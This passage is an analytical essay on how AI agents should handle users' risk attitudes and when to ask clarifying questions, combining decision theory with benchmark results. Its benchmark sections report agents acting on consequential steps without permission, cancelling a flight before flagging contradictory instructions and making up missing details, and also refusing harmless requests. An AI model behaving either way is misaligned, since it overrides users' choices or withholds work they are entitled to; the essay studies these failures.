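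The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a case with higher stakes. An automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and doesn't think that choice is irrational or immoral. But a designer might have to set one policy for 100 such emergencies, all independent. Always trying to save three would save 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the safer policy guarantees. From the designer's position, the safer policy looks unreasonably cautious.

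### Does the agent stand in for its user or its designer?

Thoma calls this question the moral proxy problem. An agent that stands in for the user should make each choice as she would, including her caution about a single gamble. An agent that stands in for the designer should consider the combined result of all the choices it makes for everyone, which favours risk neutrality. The agent can't follow both perspectives when they lead to different choices.

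Both sides have good arguments. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so a designer who imposes one attitude on everyone takes over decisions that users used to make. Users also have to live with the results, and often feel responsible for what their agent did. But designers are setting a policy for thousands of choices. A designer who makes every agent cautious out of respect for individual users can be almost certain that the total result will be worse.

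Thoma's calculations assume that the gambles are independent. This is roughly true of flights to business meetings, because the meetings are rescheduled for unrelated reasons, but a market crash hits every portfolio on the same day. Managing 100,000 portfolios instead of one doesn't reduce that risk, so the designer's argument for risk neutrality is much weaker for investments than for flights.

Even when the risks are independent, a traveller who has to buy a second ticket gets nothing from the money that other travellers saved. A booking service could fix this by acting as an insurer. It could buy non-refundable fares, promise every traveller a free rebooking, and charge each of them $1,100. Its average cost would be $1,080 per traveller, and each traveller would pay $50 less than for the refundable fare. The service would then bear the risk, so it could be risk-neutral without exposing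 any traveller to a loss.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxies from off-the-shelf tools by how much of the user's attitude to risk an agent should adopt. They compare agents to people who act for others. A personal assistant works out with the client how to behave, while a lawyer's conduct is also limited by professional standards. A proxy is like the assistant in that it copies its user's attitude, while a tool stays within limits set by its developer.

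A proxy that knows nothing about its user has no preferences to copy, so it still needs a default. The two models differ mainly in what happens after the user answers. If she says she would accept almost any risk for a higher return, a proxy follows her answer, while a tool takes no more risk than its limit allows. The limit protects a user who misunderstood the question, but it also prevents the tool from taking as much risk as a user wants when she meant her answer.

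Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents can expose their developers to legal and reputational harm. Clients, meanwhile, rarely complain about gains they never saw. A developer might therefore choose a very cautious default, even though in the portfolio example this default costs most users over $1,000 a year.

Because information about people's risk attitudes is rough, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made classes may work better than learning each person's attitude. The portfolio example supports this. Suppose the agent learns only whether a user's γ is 2 or higher, and assumes the average γ of about 5.3 for everyone in the higher class. The average loss falls from $356 to $28, so this one distinction provides 92% of the benefit of knowing everyone's exact γ.

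### How the default changes the value of asking

A perfect answer about risk tolerance would remove the average loss shown in the portfolio table. It would save the user an average of $356 a year if the agent starts from the best default and $942 if it starts from the most cautious one. If asking cost the user $500, the agent should ask only if it starts from the most cautious default.

The same thing happens in the earlier choice between a certain $60 and a coin flip. If there is a 20% chance that the user is cautious, a perfect answer is worth $20 to an agent that takes the coin flip by default. An agent that follows Buchak's rule takes the $60 by default, so a perfect answer is worth $32 to it. However, it could gain $12 of that $32 without asking, by switching its default to the coin flip.

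A defender of Buchak's rule would reply that the agent isn't entitled to that $12 until the user has accepted the risk. On this view, the user's answer gives the agent permission as well as information. Buchak leaves open whether it is knowledge of someone's preferences or his consent that makes it acceptable to take a risk for him. If it is consent, even an agent certain of the user's attitude would have to ask. Either way, a cautious default leads to more questions, and a designer who chooses one should take the extra interruptions into account.

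### Why a free answer can't hurt under expected utility

Whatever default it uses, the agent must also decide whether to ask, and here the standard theory gives a reassuring result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who is about to make a decision. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Janina Hosiasson had already published the result in 1931. The proof is short:

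1. After each possible answer, the agent picks the option that is best according to its new belief. This is at least as good, by that belief, as the option it would have picked without asking.
2. This remains true when the agent averages over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is.
3. The average value of the original option over all the answers is the same as its value before the question. Asking is therefore at least as good as not asking.

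Asking is strictly better if the answer might make the original option no longer the best. The proof requires that the agent update its belief by the usual rules of probability and that what it learns be true. A user who wrongly calls herself "tolerant" doesn't violate the second condition, because the agent learns only that she said so, which is true.

True information can lead to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, all equally likely. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you stay in. If you then learn that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and you go out. You get 6 instead of 8 if it is windy, but 14 instead of 8 if it is sunny, which is just as likely. Finding out whether it is raining is therefore worth about 1.3 on average. Good's theorem guarantees that the gains are at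 least as large as the losses, provided that the agent weights both by their probabilities.

### An agent that would refuse a free answer

An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may find the gains too small. Suppose a risky option is worth $100 to a tolerant user and $0 to a cautious one, while a safe option is worth $85 to both. These amounts are certainty equivalents, so they already reflect each user's attitude to risk, and the agent is uncertain only about which kind of user it has. It is 80% sure that the user is tolerant, and it can ask a free question that both kinds of user answer correctly 80% of the time.

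Without asking, an agent that maximises the average takes the safe option, since the risky one averages only $80. If it asks, it hears "tolerant" 68% of the time. It is then 94% sure that the user is tolerant, and takes the risk. The rest of the time it hears "cautious" and plays safe. Overall, there are three possible results:

- a 64% chance of $100, when a tolerant user answers correctly
- a 32% chance of $85, when the agent hears "cautious"
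- a 4% chance of $0, when a cautious user says "tolerant" by mistake

The average is $91.20, so the free question is worth $6.20.

Now take an agent that uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², squaring the probability of doing better. It also plays safe without asking. If it asks, the worst result is $0, there is a 96% chance of getting at least $85, and there is a 64% chance of getting another $15. The value of asking is:

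- 0.96² × $85 + 0.64² × $15 = $84.48

That is $0.52 less than the $85 it can have without asking, so this agent refuses the free question.

The agent could avoid the loss by asking and then ignoring the answer, but it foresees that it won't. After hearing "tolerant", it values the risky option at 0.94² × $100, or about $88.60, so it will take the risk. Before it asks, the chance of gaining the extra $15 is 64%, which squaring reduces to 41%. After the answer, the chance is 94%, which squaring reduces only to 89%. The agent therefore gives more weight to the possible gain after the answer than it did when deciding whether to ask.

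The result depends on how reliable the answer is:

| Accuracy of the answer | Value to the agent that averages | Value to the agent that squares |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $3.30 | nothing |
| 75% | $4.75 | −$2.89 |
| 80% | $6.20 | −$0.52 |
| 90% | $9.10 | $4.41 |
| 100% | $12.00 | $9.60 |

At 70%, the second agent would play safe whatever answer it heard, so asking can't hurt. Asking can hurt when the answer is just convincing enough to act on. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that a perfect answer never harms such agents if they satisfy a weak condition called dominance.

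A second question also removes the problem. If the agent takes the risk only after two independent "tolerant" answers, the chance of ending up with $0 falls from 4% to 0.8%, and asking is worth $2.58 even to the agent that squares. After one "tolerant" answer, this agent would rather ask again than act, so it will follow the plan.

### Is refusing information irrational?

The example is one case of a general result. In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) proves that anyone who violates a condition called independence will sometimes turn down free information. Independence means that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when there is some chance that you will get a third prize instead of either.

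The agent that squares probabilities violates independence. It prefers a 94% chance of $100 to a certain $85. But if there is a 32% chance that it will receive $85 whatever it chooses, it prefers the option that guarantees $85. People who make the Allais choices described earlier also violate independence, so they too would sometimes refuse a free answer.

Wakker counts this in favour of expected utility, because he thinks free information should always be welcome under a good theory of choice. He excludes ordinary reasons for not wanting to know, such as fear of bad news or the effort of remembering the information, and says that a model should include these as drawbacks. He also admits that the argument can look circular, since a defender of independence could explain away any apparent violation by finding a hidden drawback.

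Others accept the conclusion. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), an earlier paper by Buchak, argues that looking for more evidence isn't always a rational way to pursue one's goals, because the possible gains may not make up for the risk of being misled. She suggests that refusing evidence might still be a failing in someone trying to form accurate beliefs.

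Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that this second standard doesn't help. If Buchak's kind of caution is rational, someone who cares only about accuracy should apply the same caution to the chance of becoming less accurate, and so should sometimes avoid evidence too. They don't say whether we should reject this kind of caution or accept that avoiding evidence is sometimes rational.

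They also point out that all these arguments assume people foresee what they will later prefer and can't commit to acting against those preferences. This is often realistic for people, but a designer can program an agent to keep to a plan. An agent that could commit itself to ignoring an 80% accurate answer would neither lose nor gain anything by hearing it.

### Whose attitude should decide whether to ask?

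The agent cannot use the user's attitude to risk to decide whether to ask, because that attitude is what it would be asking about. Otherwise it would seem natural to use her attitude here as well, since she will bear the consequences.

The circle is a practical problem because the two kinds of user in the example would disagree about whether the agent should ask. If it doesn't ask, both get $85. If it does, a tolerant user has an 80% chance of getting $100 and otherwise gets $85, so she gains $12 on average. A cautious user gets $85 if she answers correctly and nothing if she doesn't, so she loses $17 on average. If each user knew her own attitude, and knew that she might describe it wrongly, the tolerant one would want the agent to ask and the cautious one would prefer it to play safe without asking.

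Averaging the two views gives 0.8 × $12 − 0.2 × $17, the same $6.20 as before. But taking a plain average means being neutral about which user the agent has, so it assumes one of the attitudes in dispute. Applying Buchak's rule to the question gives the opposite result. The agent would assume that the user is cautious and never ask unless the answer was sure to be right. It would then keep treating her as cautious, however tolerant she was.

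Campbell-Moore and Salow discuss a similar choice about whose attitude should count when judging a decision to gather evidence. On one view, the person's own attitude counts. On another, a decision is acceptable if it is best under some reasonable attitude, and required only if it is best under all of them. If both averaging and squaring are reasonable, the second view would allow but not require the agent to ask in this example. That avoids the circle, but the designer still has to choose whether the agent asks.

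Risk neutrality is the better choice for most questions. An agent asks many people many questions, and their mistakes in answering are mostly independent, so the designer's argument from large numbers is stronger here than for investments. The amounts at stake are also usually smaller than in the main decision, and a neutral agent never turns down a free answer that might be useful.

A designer can make the agent more cautious and still keep that last advantage. The agent can apply a curve to the dollar amounts before averaging, as Balter and Schweizer do with their function v, instead of squaring probabilities. With a square-root curve, the free question in the example is worth about $2.43, compared with $6.20 for a neutral agent. Its value can never fall below zero, because Good's theorem applies to any agent that maximises an average. The agent could also ask a user who sounds tolerant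 to confirm her answer before it takes a large risk. That would cut the cautious user's average loss from $17 to $3.40, if her second answer is independent of her first.

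## Do present AI agents ask when they should?

The calculations so far assume that the agent notices when the user's answer could change its choice. Recent tests suggest that AI agents often fail to notice this, and that they ask less when carrying out a task than when only judging a proposed action.

### Judging an action and taking it

DelegationBench, the set of 156 scenarios described earlier, includes 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user tells an agent to clean up a folder, and the agent moves a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other.

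Pochampally asked ten models whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse, and compared their answers with the majority view of three annotators. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Agreement with annotators | Acted when annotators would not | Held back when annotators would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | 37% | 20% |
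| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 59% | 26% |

Nine of the ten models had a higher rate of acting too readily than of holding back too much. But a high agreement score doesn't show that a model responds to the right things. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest score, yet it acted just as readily when the stakes were higher. Pochampally also wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It matched the annotators' judgments more often than eight of the models did, although its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An agent that ignores the stakes can't apply the value-of-information rule, because it would treat a $12 loss and a $271 loss alike.

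Other models did respond to the stakes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, 13 also differed in some other way. When Pochampally left those pairs out, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 42 percentage points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 100.

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to complete with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, even though it could always ask. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with dangerous actions. Older models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about it in the abstract,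 but none acted safely in more than 26% of the tests. Developers therefore can't learn how often an agent will check with users just by asking the model what it would do. Extra reasoning may not make agents ask more, since small models in the REVOIR tests asked less at higher reasoning settings.

The wording of a question also matters. Whenever a model asked a question during these tasks, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model acted 97.5% of the time after a simple request for permission, but only 65% of the time after a question that offered an alternative, mostly because "yes" didn't answer the question. Similarly, a traveller's "yes" to "Would you like the refundable fare or the cheaper one?" doesn't indicate which fare to book.

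### Is there a correct rate of asking?

The three annotators, all computer-science students, agreed unanimously on 79 of the 156 scenarios. Pochampally measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.543 for whether to act at all and 0.437 for which of the four responses to choose.

Some of that disagreement is probably error, but some may be legitimate, because a person who doesn't mind interruptions, or who has more to lose from a mistake, should want more questions than someone else in the same situation. So no single rate of asking is correct for everyone. Changing which annotator served as the reference moved Claude Sonnet 5's score by up to 25 points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Each annotator agreed with the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios, so the best model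 nearly matched the agreement between people.

The scenarios also can't show how often an agent should ask in everyday use. In 71 of the 149 scenarios with a majority choice, that choice was to ask for permission, but Pochampally invented the scenarios, and real tasks may involve far fewer doubtful cases. The matched pairs provide better evidence, because an agent that never reacts to higher stakes is making a mistake whatever the right overall rate of asking is.

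### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

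The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models got 81% of tasks right where they should act, but only 59% where they should stop. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks where it should stop. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at recognising when to stop, so this weakness may not disappear as models become more capable.

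Models also sometimes raised problems too late. Seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. A question about a non-refundable fare is similarly useless after the agent has bought the ticket. In tasks where the problem appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. The models were also no more careful when they could change something. Among tasks where they should have stopped, they said they were stopping in 63% of those that involved changing something and 62% of those that only required information.

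AgentAbstain also reviews earlier benchmarks that found similar problems. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. In ToolBeHonest, leading models scored only 37% to 45% at recognising tasks they couldn't complete with their tools. In other benchmarks, models made the opposite mistake and refused harmless requests. Telling an agent to ask more often could therefore replace one mistake with another. It could also tire users, who already approve nearly every permission request from Claude Code.

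### What developers tell their models

Models do much better when someone gives them an exact rule. Pochampally gave three models written policies that specified when to act and when to ask, and the models chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions.

Developers' general guidance is less exact. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to look for ways to avoid time-consuming stops during long tasks, for example by making choices that are clear and reversible. It adds that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider different interpretations of an unclear request, state their assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate, while keeping in mind the burden that questions place on the user.

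Both companies want the model to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of an interruption, as the value-of-information rule prescribes. But the model has to estimate both itself. Estimating the harm of a wrong guess about a gamble also requires some information about the user's risk attitude, which general guidance can't supply.

### Training models to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to ask about ambiguous queries. Their main tests used financial tables, where "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" might refer to 2018 or 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards correct answers and adds two other rewards:

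- Each clarifying question earns a reward in proportion to log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply). A fixed copy of the model supplies both probabilities.
- Each conversation earns 0.3 points if the model asks about an ambiguous query, −0.3 if it fails to ask about one, −0.3 if it asks about a clear query, and nothing if it answers a clear query directly.

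The first reward teaches the model what to ask, and the second teaches it when. For a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the results were:

| Additional rewards | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Only the one for when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Only the one for what to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
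| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |

By comparison, an untrained model given the choice asked a question for 33% of ambiguous queries and 41% of clear ones. The trained model tells the two apart much better, but only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test queries have the same mix, about three in five of the trained model's questions are unnecessary.

Like a confidence threshold, the reward for when to ask doesn't account for the stakes. Taken alone, it makes asking worthwhile whenever the chance that a query is ambiguous is above one in three, whether the answer affects a $2 purchase or someone's savings. Li and colleagues also trained the model with a simulated user who knew what the query meant and answered accurately. Real people describe their own risk tolerance much less reliably.

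Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to question the user while an agent works. The small model's reward is the increase in the average log-probability it assigns to each word or word fragment of the user's true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, so a distracting question can score worse than not asking.

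In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the trained model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps in total. Paired with one of these agents, Qwen3-8B, the untrained version of the same model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Allowing more questions raised the success rate up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell. The gains are somewhat uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks.

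How much questions helped also depended on how capable the agent was. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with no questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% when it knew everything the user wanted from the start. Full information added only 2.6 points because the agent failed most tasks for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger agent, gained 6.4 points from the trained questioner.

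### Does any test involve risk tolerance?

No published benchmark appears to test whether an agent asks about risk tolerance when the right choice depends on it. The tests above cover missing facts, permission, contradictions and dangerous actions. Research on financial advice comes closer, but it mostly examines what models do with an answer they already have. For example, *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses people's repeated answers to risk-tolerance questions to audit models' advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026), another study of investment advice, leaves open whether models would do better if they gathered information over several turns.

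A matched pair of test cases could fill this gap. In one version of the flight to Washington, the refundable fare would cost $910 instead of $1,150. It would then be safer and cheaper on average than the $900 non-refundable fare, so the agent should buy it without asking about risk. In the original version, the better fare depends on the traveller's attitude to risk (γ), so a question may be worth asking. An agent that asked in both versions, or in neither, would fail.

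### Can agents follow a stated risk attitude?

An answer helps only if the agent can act on it. Written instructions improved Claude's predictions in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but other studies show that models can miss differences between risk attitudes or exaggerate them.

*AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of share-picking agents built at the investment company BlackRock with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent told to be risk-averse recommended selling one company's shares because the price was volatile, but recommended buying them when told to be risk-neutral. Instructions to be risk-seeking produced almost the same results as instructions to be risk-neutral, so the researchers left the risk-seeking instructions out of the final evaluation.

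*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found a different overlap when models set the minimum price for an auction. Risk-seeking instructions raised the price, but risk-averse ones led to about the same prices as no instruction. A user who asked such an agent to be careful might see no change, because it was already acting cautiously.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that models overreacted to instructions about risk attitude. The risk-averse instruction gave the example "You would only pay $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." If only the prizes count, this implies a γ of about 0.24, which is fairly mild. The models then bid in sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in these auctions is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your risk attitude. But the risk-averse instruction increased average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71, and a risk-seeking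 instruction made Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by 8.40 on average. The models apparently treated a risk attitude as a reason to bid lower or higher.

*One Size Fits None* found a related fault in models' investment advice, which relied mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and gave little weight to age, income, investment timeline or need for cash. Asking about risk tolerance could make such a model's advice worse if the model then neglects facts that matter more, such as the client's future earnings.

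Models can also fail to use a simple decision rule when they have other work to do. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested three models from 2024 on difficult science questions, with stated rewards and penalties. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models should have refused every question, but they refused only 6% to 42% of them. When the same payoffs applied to a gamble about which of four boxes held a prize, they refused 93% to 99%. In samples of 100 responses, the models calculated expected values in 95 of the gambles but only 4 of the science questions. Splitting the work into separate steps consistently improved their decisions. A booking agent that can handle a lottery may similarly fail to use γ while comparing fares and reading cancellation rules.

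### Guessing a risk attitude from a description

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether two small models could infer people's risk attitudes from 400 invented personal descriptions. One, a version of Llama, labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. The gap was much smaller when it had to invest $10 as each person would, and it put an average of $5.11 in shares for women and $6.33 for men. Neither model's choices between gambles and sure amounts differed significantly by gender or age group.

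In many studies, women are somewhat more risk-averse than men on average, but demographic characteristics leave large differences between people unexplained. An agent that believed the 94.5% figure would rarely ask a woman about risk. In the coin-flip example, it would value a perfect answer from her at $2.20. If the true chance that she was cautious were 60%, the answer would be worth $16.

Liu, Yang and Tam then trained models to match each person's supposed risk attitude, and report that this helped in complex tasks. But the target labels came from the same kind of classification, not from the choices of real people, so this training could make a model's stereotypes more consistent without making them more accurate.

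### What models assume by default

Models also differ in the risk attitude they adopt when nobody specifies one. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three models investor questionnaires and found that Gemini was moderate, Llama was more conservative and GPT was moderately aggressive. The scores changed when the researchers assigned the models a different risk tolerance.

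A model's default attitude to risk may not carry over from one task to another. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Gemini as conservative and nearly unaffected by changes in the danger it faced or the resources it had. The Llama model that Liu, Yang and Tam tested was risk-seeking when choosing between gambles, and weighted losses only about half as heavily as gains. The studies may have used different versions of these models, which could explain part of the conflict between their results. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares the same models across drone navigation, medical triage and investing, and finds that only some have consistent risk attitudes.

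A single number can also misrepresent a model's default risk attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) warns that many researchers fit a utility function to a model's choices without first checking that it predicts those choices well. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) instead measures certainty equivalents directly, for nine models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

Even a default close to the human average would not suit many users. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and copies of Llama-3.3-70B chose where to look for food while avoiding predators. Average risk preference was similar, at 0.65 for the model and 0.74 for people on the study's scale, but the standard deviation was 0.19 across copies of the model and 0.33 across people. A developer who tested an agent on simulated users like these would see too few very cautious or very risk-tolerant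 ones, and would underestimate how much asking about risk helps.
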